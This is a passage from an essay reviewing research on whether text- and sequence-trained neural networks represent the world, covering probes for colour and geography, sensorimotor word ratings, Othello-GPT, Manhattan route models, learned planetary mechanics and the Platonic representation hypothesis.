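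An octopus with such a map would know that Lyon lies between Paris and Marseille, but not which way is north or that the dots are places where people live. So it would lack the connection to real things, which is what Bender and Koller care about, but it would have much of the structure right. If it also used the map to answer questions about routes, the map would count as a representation.

### Colours, places and musical notes

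In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues looked for this kind of structure in colour words. They took language models trained only on text and compared the models' internal representations of colour terms with a standard space in which distance reflects how different two colours look to people. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. The correspondence was partial, but the models had no cameras or human feedback, so they came very close to learning from form alone.

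In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for representations of places and dates in Llama 2 models. They fed in the names of tens of thousands of places and trained probes to predict latitude and longitude from weighted sums of the models' activations. In the largest model, the probe accounted for about 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world, but it did much worse for places within New York City. Other probes could predict when historical figures died and when songs, films and books came out.

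Some of this map may come straight from word counts, and what the probes found is also in some doubt. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole country out of a probe's training, the probe tended to put that country's cities in the right direction but not the right place. This suggests that part of its accuracy came from recognising which country a city belonged to. The probe also learned from true coordinates, so the experimenters supplied the connection between the model's map and the Earth, which the octopus would not have had.

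Raja Marjieh and colleagues (2024) studied GPT models only through their answers. They gave the models pairs of colours, written as computer colour codes, and pairs of tones, written as frequencies, and asked how similar each pair was. They also tested loudness, speech consonants, taste and the character of musical sounds. The answers correlated with people's judgements in all six cases. They were enough to reconstruct the colour wheel and the spiral of musical pitch, in which notes an octave apart sound alike. But people have written a lot about colour codes and octaves, so the models may have relied on textbooks about perception rather than on how people ordinarily talk about what they see and hear.

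### Rating flowers by smell and by torso

These tests covered a few topics where one might expect text to do well. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tried a much wider range. They used 4,442 English words that thousands of people had already rated on 18 dimensions:

- Seven dimensions didn't ask about any particular sense or body part. They included how pleasant, exciting, concrete or easy to picture the thing is.
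- Six asked how strongly people experience it through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body.
- Five asked how strongly people experience it through actions of the foot or leg, hand or arm, mouth or throat, torso, and rest of the head.

They put the same questions, slightly reworded, to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, four times each. When they asked how far "you" experience a flower by smelling it, the model kept replying that it had no body, so they asked about "human beings" instead.

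The models' ratings had correlations above 0.5 with the human averages on most of the seven general dimensions. GPT-4's correlation was 0.93 for both pleasantness and concreteness. Correlations for the senses and for actions were significantly lower, though GPT-4's were still 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for the hand or arm.

Because people also disagree with each other, Xu and colleagues tested whether models agreed with individual people less well than people agreed with one another. They found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general dimensions, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on actions. GPT-4 accounted for all six of those results on the senses and actions. The test is quite lenient, because a model that gives something like the average opinion will agree with a randomly chosen person better than most people do, as all four models did on pleasantness. The failures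 on smell and leg movements are therefore more informative.

Xu and colleagues then treated each word's ratings as its position in a space, and measured whether the models placed words near the same neighbours as people did, such as "pasta" near "noodles". For OpenAI's models, the match with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the general dimensions, but about 0.21 lower for actions. For Google's, it was about 0.23 lower for both senses and actions. So the steady decline they describe from general to sensory to motor features is partly a blend of two patterns.

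### Adding pictures

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images and text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text only. If images help, the gains from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and from PaLM to Gemini should be largest on dimensions related to sight. Xu and colleagues measured how closely each dimension relates to sight by correlating people's ratings on it with their ratings for vision. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy something is to picture and 0.01 for taste.

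The connection with sight explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 and 26% in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Touch improved too, which makes sense because people can often see how something would feel.

But the newer models differed from the older ones in many ways besides the images, and the companies disclose little about the training. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the effect of images hard to isolate. A better test would compare models of the same family and size, with and without vision.

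### Newer models

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) happened to include such a comparison in *The Grounding Gap*. They tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Their human ratings differed from those in the earlier study, covering 751 nouns on 14 dimensions. They also used a different form of question, asking how far one relates a word to colour, say, or to morality. Only one dimension, "self-motion", concerned action.

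The table gives correlations with human ratings for six of the models. "8B" means eight billion parameters.

| Model | Trained on images | Senses | Self-motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | yes | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 8B | no | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 12B | yes | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | yes | 0.30 | 0.56 |

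The gap has clearly narrowed on the senses. Larger models in a family did far better than smaller ones. Llama 3.1, for example, rose from −0.16 at 8 billion parameters to 0.73 at 70 billion. Images don't seem to be essential, since the text-only Qwen3 scored much higher than the same-size version trained on images. Across all 14 dimensions, the best model averaged 0.76. It is less clear how close this comes to human agreement, because Chlapanis and colleagues give the human ceiling as about 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another.

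Models still perform poorly on self-motion, and larger models don't always score better. Llama's score fell slightly from the small model to the large one.

The same models did much worse when the prompt didn't specify a dimension. In a study by Marcel Harpaintner and colleagues, people had listed whatever came to mind for abstract nouns, which for "art" might be a painting or a feeling of awe. Chlapanis and colleagues asked each model to do the same for 293 nouns, then counted how often each noun drew each of four kinds of answer: things one can sense or do, feelings and inner states, social matters, and associations with other words. No model's pattern had a correlation above 0.38 with the human one, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and their answers resembled each other's more than they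 resembled people's. The original participants had answered in German, which may explain some of the difference, but a second set of human data gave a similar result.

### What is missing when the ratings differ

Xu and colleagues suggest that one reason for the poor results on actions is that models can't learn information missing from their training text, and people don't often write down what their legs and torso are doing. For example, writers don't need to tell readers that a person bends slightly to smell a flower.

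In other cases, a model seems to have the information but does not show it when asked. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) used the same sensory and motor ratings as Xu's group to test GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and later OpenAI model. At first, its ratings for vision had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, although it had been trained on images and GPT-4 had matched individual people on vision three years earlier. The newer model very likely contained some information about which things people can see.

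Wu's group then fine-tuned the model on human ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. Its correlation with human ratings rose above 0.8 on 7 of the 11 dimensions. Since the test words were new, the model must already have had information about how they resembled the training words. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings of the senses alone also improved its English ratings of actions, though touching something usually involves using one's hands.

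Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions about perception hardly improved the model's ratings, which suggests that the training that did improve them mostly taught the model how to do the rating task. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the model had gained anything like bodily experience.

Chlapanis and colleagues found a similar mismatch inside two small Gemma models. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that splits activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, even for senses on which the models' own answers were poor. Picking the best of many features inflates such correlations. But when the researchers amplified the feature for the senses, the model listed more things one can sense or do, by about 5 percentage points, so the feature had some influence on behaviour.

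The ratings may also measure something other than what a model represents. Gemma 3 12B scored 0.69 on self-motion, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far more capable model, scored 0.12. The gap probably comes from differences in how the two models handle the odd question of how strongly one relates a word to self-motion, since Gemini surely encodes no less about how things move. A person who has never been able to walk could probably rate "kick" correctly for the leg, so even a perfect score would show only that a model can report what people typically experience.

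Much of the sensory gap in 2025 probably came from the choice of models and the way researchers questioned them. The motor gap is harder to dismiss because it appears with two different sets of ratings. But no one has yet tested whether models that rate actions badly also make bad predictions about them, such as which way a pulled drawer will slide.

### Whose practice

The practice-first claim implies that a model trained on text should represent nothing about the world, because the model has never done anything. As a claim about each individual learner, it is false for the arrangement of colours and the layout of cities, which such models do represent. People born blind similarly learn from language why bananas share a colour and cars don't.

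A defender can reply that the people who wrote the text did the practice. They looked at paint, walked to the next town and burned their tongues, and the model learns from what they wrote. Xu and colleagues mention that some researchers go as far as calling language a surrogate body. The reply is largely right about where the information comes from. But the practice is someone else's, as it was with V-JEPA 2's robot recordings, so the reply gives up the claim that an individual learner's own practice determines what it represents. Applying the claim to whole species gave up the same thing.

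Data need not come from practice. An automatic weather station records the temperature every hour without exploring or getting better at anything. A network trained to predict its next readings could learn that summers are warmer than winters. People built the station, but if that counts as the relevant practice, it is hard to imagine any data that doesn't come from practice.

The practice-first claim is more plausible for know-how that people never put into words. If what matters is the practice of the people who wrote the text, text-only models should be worst at things that everyone does and nobody describes. The weak results on actions fit this prediction, but they fit equally well with the simpler idea that models don't learn what isn't in their data. Separating the two explanations would require a skill that people have described in full but readers still can't grasp without trying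 it. If models also failed to grasp it, however much text they had, that would be evidence for the practice-first claim.

Practice may also reduce how much text a system needs to learn. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would take 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. A child who encounters real flowers learns what a flower is from much less language. Rafiee and Sutton's case for agents that learn from their own experience looks stronger as an argument about how efficiently a system can learn than about what it can learn.

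A text-only model has no body or senses, so only its task can determine what it represents. That task is to predict words, and people write about almost everything, so nearly any fact about the world could help it predict some sentence. The task-relativity claim therefore oddly implies that a system with such a narrow way of interacting with the world can benefit from representing colours and cities, which it can't see or visit.

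## Machines trained on narrow data: board games, taxi routes and planets, 2022 to 2026

Ordinary text covers so many subjects that nobody can list what a language model needs to represent to predict it. Several groups have therefore trained the same kind of network from scratch on one narrow type of sequence, such as the moves of a board game, where they know every state of the world behind the data. Most of these networks are *transformers*, which predict the next item in a sequence by looking back at the earlier ones.

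### Othello without a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and every trapped disc changes colour. One move can therefore alter squares all over the board. A player must know the colours of the discs, as well as which squares are empty, to work out which moves are legal.

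Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. Each move was one of 60 symbols, one for every square except the four in the middle, which start filled. The symbols began with random numerical codes, so nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4, or that there was a board at all. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 championship games.

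The network trained on random games made an illegal first choice 0.01% of the time and the one trained on championship games 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the network had memorised games, the experimenters removed all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves and trained it again. The retrained network made an illegal choice 0.02% of the time.

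They then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Probes that used only a weighted sum got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. The best two-layer probe got only 1.7% wrong. The same kind of probe got about 25% wrong on an untrained network, so most of the improvement must have come from what Othello-GPT had learned.

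Li and colleagues tested whether the network used this information by changing it. They picked a disc and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output changed to the opposite colour. The next layer partly restored the original colour, so they repeated the adjustment in each later layer. They then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, which the network could not have memorised.

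### "Mine" and "yours"

The weighted-sum probes had failed because the experimenters trained them to detect whether each disc was black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move.

Let $c$ be $1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, and let $p$ be $1$ on Black's turn and $-1$ on White's. The network stores something like the product $c\,p$, which is $1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours". A probe has to multiply this by $p$ again to recover the colour, and a weighted sum can't do that. When Nanda's group used a weighted sum to predict "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, it was correct for 99.6% of squares, compared with 75% for the colours.

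They could also change a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer. This left 0.10 errors in the predicted moves, about as few as the more complicated method did.

The network records the discs as "mine" and "yours", which suits its task. The rules are the same for both players, so it can use one set of calculations for every turn. This agrees with the task-relativity claim. Tests of the claim can mislead, though, because an experimenter who had stopped at the first probe would have concluded that the network had no simple record of the board.

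The network's record of the board was less complete late in the game. From about the thirtieth move, the probes became less accurate, and the network often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough to find the legal moves when few squares are empty. But changing a disc in the network's record late in the game still changed its predictions, so the network apparently used the record as well as any shortcuts.

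The main finding extends beyond one small network. Yuan and Søgaard (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy on their measure, and that the models represented it in very similar ways.

Othello-GPT is a difficult case for the practice-first claim. The network didn't play Othello during training, and its best version learned from games that a computer program generated by choosing legal moves at random. Those games contained no skill for the network to inherit, whereas a defender of the claim can say that the writers of a language model's training text did the practising.

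### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The results from Othello encouraged the idea that a network trained to predict sequences will learn a model of the world that produced them. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, computed routes between them, and wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north, east, north-east".

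The researchers made three sets of routes. The first contained the shortest route for each trip. For the second, they randomly changed the lengths of the streets to imitate traffic, then found the shortest routes. The third contained random walks through the city.

All three networks did very well by the usual standards. Given a new start and destination, they produced a legal route 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and a probe identified the current intersection from the activations more than 90% of the time.

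However, making legal moves is weak evidence that a program has a map of the board. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Two different positions may also allow the same moves for many turns. A theorem from the 1950s, by John Myhill and Anil Nerode, guarantees that some sequence of moves is legal from one position and not from the other, but that sequence may be long.

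They therefore tested longer continuations. First, they gave a network two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, and checked whether it allowed the same continuations after both. Second, they gave it routes to different places and checked whether it allowed continuations that were legal after only one route following that route alone. A network counted as allowing a continuation if it gave every turn a probability above 1%.

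They also tested the networks on forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. The last column shows how many trips the networks completed legally when that probability was 10%.

| Training routes | Number | Same place treated alike | Different places told apart | Trips completed with detours |
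|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 31 million | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 50% | 100% | 100% |

When the experimenters replaced only 1% of turns, the first network completed 69% of trips. Its training routes averaged about 40 symbols, so roughly two thirds of trips of that length would have had no detour. This suggests that a single detour usually made a trip fail.

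To show what city the networks' directions implied, the researchers used an algorithm to reconstruct maps from 6,400 generated routes. It kept the real intersections and added a street wherever a route took a turn that doesn't exist. The map from the random-walk network had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. A map made from correct routes with random mistakes added at the same rate was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just occasional random mistakes. Because the maps were reconstructed from the network's output, they do not directly show its internal representations.

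The test of continuations is rather harsh on the networks trained only on shortest routes. A turn that leads away from the destination is legal, but these networks are right to give it a probability of almost zero, and the test counts this as a failure to recognise a legal street. It also fails a network on a pair of routes if just one of 30 sampled continuations gets a different verdict.

The detours are better evidence because the networks responded to them by taking turns that don't exist. A driver with a map of Manhattan could recover from a detour she had never taken before. The first two networks seem to have learned to follow efficient routes without learning enough about the streets to do anything else.

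### Why random games taught more than championship games

Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to both versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games treated different move sequences leading to the same board alike 98% of the time, while the version trained on championship games almost never did. When the experimenters replaced 10% of moves with other legal ones at random, the random-game version still completed 97% of games legally, compared with only 5% for the championship version.

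The training data explain much of this difference. In a random game, the next move is equally likely to be any legal one. If $L(b)$ is the set of legal moves on board $b$, the best possible prediction for move $a$ is

$$p(a \mid \text{earlier moves}) = \frac{1}{|L(b)|}$$

if $a$ is in $L(b)$, and zero otherwise. To predict well, the network has to find every legal move, including the foolish ones. The earlier moves matter only through the board they produce, so it loses nothing by treating two routes to the same board alike.

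Champions avoid most legal moves, so a network that predicts their games can ignore many of those moves without losing much accuracy, but it benefits from distinguishing good moves from bad ones. It may also benefit from treating two routes to the same board differently, because the order of moves may reveal something about the players' style or plans.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues supports this explanation. They changed the network's record of each square in turn and measured the effect on its chosen move. In the version trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the version trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about strategy. So the championship network hadn't simply learned less about Othello.

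But the random set was also about 180 times larger, so the comparison mixes the variety of the games with their number. The taxi routes help to separate the two. The routes with simulated traffic contained about 14 times as much data as the shortest routes, and the best network trained on them was much larger, but it handled detours no better than the network trained on the shortest routes. The random walks contained less than three times as much data as the traffic routes, yet the network trained on them handled detours far better. Variety therefore seems to have mattered more than quantity, at least for routes. For Othello, a network trained on 112,000 random games would make a fairer comparison.

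These results are the opposite of what the practice-first claim suggests. Networks trained on the moves of skilled players and the routes of efficient drivers represented the board and the streets less coherently than networks trained on random moves and routes. Experts avoid most of the mistakes that would show what else is possible. A defender of active learning could reply that a learner who explores makes those mistakes itself. This is a good argument for exploration as a source of data, but the networks trained on random data got the same variety from a program, without playing or driving themselves.

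### Testing how a network learns something new

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the researchers behind the taxi study turned the method of setting a network new tasks into a measurement, which they call an *inductive bias probe*. Despite its name, it doesn't read the network's activations. For Othello, it works like this:

1. Give every board a label, 0 or 1, by tossing a coin. Two sequences of moves that lead to the same board always get the same label.
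2. Pick 100 sequences and fine-tune a copy of the network to predict their labels.
3. Record the labels that this copy predicts for other sequences.
4. Start again with new coin tosses and a new copy, 100 times in all.

There is no correct label for a board that was missing from the 100 examples, so the test doesn't measure accuracy. It measures which sequences the network treats alike. If $\hat m(x)$ is the label that a copy predicts for sequence $x$, and $\phi(x)$ is the board that the sequence leads to, the two measures are

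$$R = P\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big),$$

$$D = P\big(\hat m(x) \neq \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

The first measures whether the network *respects* the state, by giving the same answer for the same board. The second measures whether it *distinguishes* states, by sometimes giving different answers for different boards. Both are necessary, because a network that answered 1 to everything would respect states perfectly without distinguishing any of them.

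Suppose sequences A and B lead to the same board and C leads to another. After four rounds of coin tosses and fine-tuning, the network predicts these labels:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A and B agree in three rounds out of four, so $R = 0.75$. A differs from C in two rounds and B differs from C in one, so $D = 3/8$. A network that used only the board would score $R = 1$ and, on average, $D = 0.5$, because two coins differ half the time. The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect on both measures. If random guessing counts as zero for $R$ and a constant answer counts as zero for $D$, the network in this example gets rescaled scores of 0.5 for $R$ and 0.75 for $D$.

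The first test used a very simple world, in which an agent moves left or right along a line. Networks did well with two positions on the line, but their scores fell as the number rose to five. They did worse still on Othello, although almost all of their predicted moves were legal. A transformer trained on 20 million random games scored 0.70 for respecting the board, no better than an untrained one given the same new tasks (0.71), and it was worse at distinguishing boards (0.62 against 0.84). Training on games improved the score for respecting the board in the other four types of network tested.

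These scores understate what the network had learned. When the new task was to say which colour had more discs, the trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%, so learning to predict moves had evidently taught it something useful about the board. Labels chosen by coin toss are also an odd test of this, because a network organised around the board would give similar boards similar labels, which lowers its score for distinguishing them. But that tendency can't explain why it gave different answers for the same board.

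### Boards with the same legal moves

The experimenters suspected that the network was grouping boards by what it had needed to predict. Two boards can have different arrangements of discs but the same legal moves, and a network that only predicts the next move can treat them as the same board. Merging states in this way, here by their legal moves, is called state abstraction.

They tested the idea by fine-tuning networks to output the whole board. The predicted boards often contained mistakes, but the legal moves on a wrong board frequently matched those on the real one. The transformer's score for distinguishing states was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. All five types of network scored higher on pairs with different legal moves.

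This is some of the clearest evidence from a trained network for the task-relativity claim, because the experimenters named the feature that the task required and then found that the network favoured it. But a score of 0.46 means that the network still distinguished many of these boards, and a weighted sum could recover an almost complete board from the original Othello-GPT. The task seems to have had more effect on which information the network used first than on which information it contained.

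### Planets without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* also applied the test to the best-known case of prediction leading to explanation. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions but didn't explain why planets move this way. Isaac Newton later explained it by a force between the sun and each planet,

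$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The same law also applies to falling apples and tides.

The experimenters simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and wrote the planets' positions as sequences totaling 20 billion symbols. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions of planets in new solar systems. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

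A planet's next position depends on the masses and on its current position and velocity relative to the sun. If the network had organised its knowledge around these quantities, it should have learned simple new tasks based on them from a few examples. But after fine-tuning on 100 such tasks, it gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

The experimenters then fine-tuned the network to predict the force. For each of five separate samples of solar systems, they used a program to search for the formula that best fit the network's predictions.

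| Sample | Formula that best fitted the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas leave out the distance. When the experimenters gave a simple model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law from that model's predictions every time. They concluded that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

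The first half of this conclusion, that the network hadn't learned Newton's law in a form it could reuse, is well supported, but the second half is weaker. The five samples came from one fine-tuned network, and a program that searches for a simple formula in poor predictions may find a different one each time because none fits. Finding the cosine of a cosine in a formula is therefore not good evidence that the network computes it.

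The task was also difficult because a planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same path whatever its mass, so $m_2$, and hence the force, is hard to infer from the path alone. The experimenters allowed for this by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data, so the network only had to work out the distance. A network trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses did no better.

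The planet's mass is nevertheless a good example of what the task-relativity claim permits a network to leave out. A network that only has to predict where a light planet will go does not need the planet's mass. It does not need forces either, if it has some other way to predict the rest of the orbit.

### How the coordinates went in

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the failure came largely from the design of the network. The 2025 experimenters had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, like a word, with its own random code. Before training, the codes for neighbouring bins were therefore no more alike than the codes for distant ones, and the network had to learn the order of the bins.

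Liu and colleagues examined the released network and found that it had learned the order of the bins only roughly. A weighted sum of the numbers in a bin's code accounted for about 86% of the variation in its true position. On the map implied by these codes, a circular orbit became a few blurred clouds. A network with such a poor map can hardly calculate a distance accurately, let alone a force that depends on the square of that distance.

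They studied the problem in a simpler setting, a point moving back and forth along a line. If $V$ is the number of bins, $D$ the number of symbols in the training data and $R^2$ the share of the variation in position that the codes account for, the error followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

According to this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. With 7,000 bins, the map eventually improved only slowly with more data, and longer codes hardly helped. Using 128 bins made the map much better, but bins that wide make the predictions coarse.

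The obvious alternative is to enter the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions are similar from the start. The 2025 experimenters had tried this, but it worked less well. Liu's group found that this was because the network uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so small errors grow, and the simulated planet soon fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. They solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct for imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, numbers worked better than bins for every amount of data they tried.

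### Ellipses or forces

Even with better inputs, the network did not learn Newton's law. A network with access to 100 past positions predicted orbits well, but a probe of its activations explained only about 90% of the variation in the force, compared with about 99.8% for the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse. The network apparently used a method like Kepler's, fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along the curve.

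Liu's group then let the network see only the last two positions. The results reversed, and probes accounted for about 99.9% of the variation in the force and about 90% of that in the ellipse's shape.

Newton's laws show why this works. If $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position relative to the sun at step $t$, $M$ is the sun's mass and $\Delta t$ is a short time between steps, then

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{\|\vec r_t\|^3}\,\Delta t^2.$$

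The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last adds the pull of the sun. A network that receives only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so it has to calculate the pull or something equivalent. This limit on how much of the past the network receives is different from the short horizon of an agent that maximizes only its next reward.

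The experiment shows that an ordinary transformer can learn a representation of force, but the experimenters made this easier than it was in 2025. They simulated one planet at a time and fixed $GM$ at 1, whereas the masses of the suns in the 2025 data varied tenfold. Two positions give a planet's speed and direction, but not how strongly its sun pulls on it, so a network that saw only two positions there would have had to guess the pull. The short context worked partly because the experimenters had fixed the strength of the pull, which the 2025 network had to infer from earlier positions.

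The evidence for both solutions also comes from probes rather than interventions. The equation makes it very likely that the two-position network uses the force, since the network has little else to work with. But the 2025 test measured whether a model tends to use forces in new tasks, and decoding a force from a network doesn't show that it has this tendency. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a probe can detect only what researchers already know to look for.

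They speculate that a network needs the underlying mechanism to handle situations very unlike its training data. A useful test, similar to a detour on a taxi route, would be to have a passing object knock a planet into a new orbit. The two-position network should recover almost at once, because its input would soon contain only positions from after the collision. The network with a long context would still be fitting its ellipse to positions from the old orbit. Neither network would be likely to handle a second sun, since both learned from systems with only one.

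### Task, design and scale

The network with the longer context predicted undisturbed orbits better. Fitting an ellipse to many positions averages out small errors, while calculating forces from two positions is more sensitive to them. So Kepler's solution is better if the task is only to predict such orbits, and the task-relativity claim explains well why the network learned it. The claim also explains why networks group Othello boards by their legal moves and why a network trained on shortest routes doesn't learn the streets those routes leave out.

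The claim does not explain the effects of the bins or the context length. The world and the task stayed the same when Liu's group changed the bins and the network's blurred map became sharp, and when they changed the context length and the network represented forces instead of ellipses. The bins could count as part of the network's senses, because they determine what reaches the rest of the network, much as a frog's eye determines what reaches its brain. But if the context length and every other design choice also count, as they would for Bosch and colleagues, the claim again fits almost any result.

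Training a larger network on more data of the same kind seems unlikely to make much difference. More routes of nearly the same type didn't produce a better map of Manhattan, nor did longer codes produce a better one of the solar system. More varied data might help more, because each new task that involves the streets or the planets makes it more useful for a network to represent them.

Large language models are trained on the broadest data, but the evidence about them is limited and increasingly dated. Vafa and colleagues gave several of them puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had only one solution, but when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it usually differed in which further clues it accepted after each set. In 2025, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of a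 planet and ten of its 450 force values, without telling them that the values were forces. Most of their guesses for the rest were poor. Much more capable models have appeared since, and they might well recognise the law of gravitation.

Another approach is to change what the network has to predict. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reuses the shortest routes through Manhattan and the tests of whether a network can tell places apart, but trains the network to predict several steps ahead. In principle, this removes one of the shortcuts, which is to treat two intersections as the same place because they allow the same turns. The available turns may differ three streets later, and the network now has to predict those too.

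## Whether capable systems converge on one representation, 2024 to 2026

Networks trained on different sets of routes through Manhattan learned very different things about the same streets. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that such differences shrink as networks become more capable. They think networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a single statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of one scene, and a capable enough network could infer the scene from either.

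If capable systems converge on one representation, a system's body, senses and tasks determine what it represents only while it is weak or narrow. Bosch and colleagues proposed an alternative, the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis, according to which networks resemble each other because developers design and train them under similar constraints. Networks with different constraints would then keep representing different things, however capable they became.

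### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. One is that fewer representations will work for a network with many tasks than for a network with few. Any representation good enough for a hundred tasks is also good enough for the first ten, but the reverse often isn't true. For example, the more goals the robot in the room had, the less it could ignore.

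Another reason is that large networks have more capacity than small ones, so they are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if there is one. The last reason is that networks tend to find simple solutions even when they have room for complicated ones. Huh's group thinks this tendency grows with size, so two large networks should settle on similar solutions.

The argument about tasks is the task-relativity claim applied to a system with many tasks. It limits which facts a network can leave out, but not how the network arranges the facts it keeps. Othello-GPT could have recorded each disc as black or white rather than "mine" or "yours" and still predicted the same moves. A shared arrangement would have to come from the other two reasons, which are less certain because several representations may be equally good, and a solution that is simple for one design may be complicated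 for another. Liu's group switched a network from representing ellipses to representing forces by changing only how many past positions it received.

Huh and colleagues also prove convergence for an idealised world, which consists of separate events. Every sense or instrument gives each event its own distinct signal, so no information is lost. The proof covers networks that learn to tell pairs of signals that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. If $P(a,b)$ is the probability that events $a$ and $b$ occur close together, such a network learns to give them the similarity

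$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

up to a constant. Two events that occur together eight times as often as chance would predict get a similarity of $\log 8$, whether the network received pictures or words.

Research on colour gives some support to the idea of convergence. Huh's group counted how often pairs of colours appeared within four pixels of each other in small photographs, then arranged the colours so that frequent neighbours were close together. The arrangement roughly resembled the standard map of how people perceive colour, and so did arrangements taken from language models.

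*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks' representations are often alike but rejects the Platonic explanation. It objects that the probabilities of events aren't a representation, so representations can't converge on them. This is a fair complaint about the wording, but the formula does describe an arrangement that two networks could share. A more serious problem is that real captions leave out most of what is in a picture. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and add that no picture could easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

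### Counting shared neighbours

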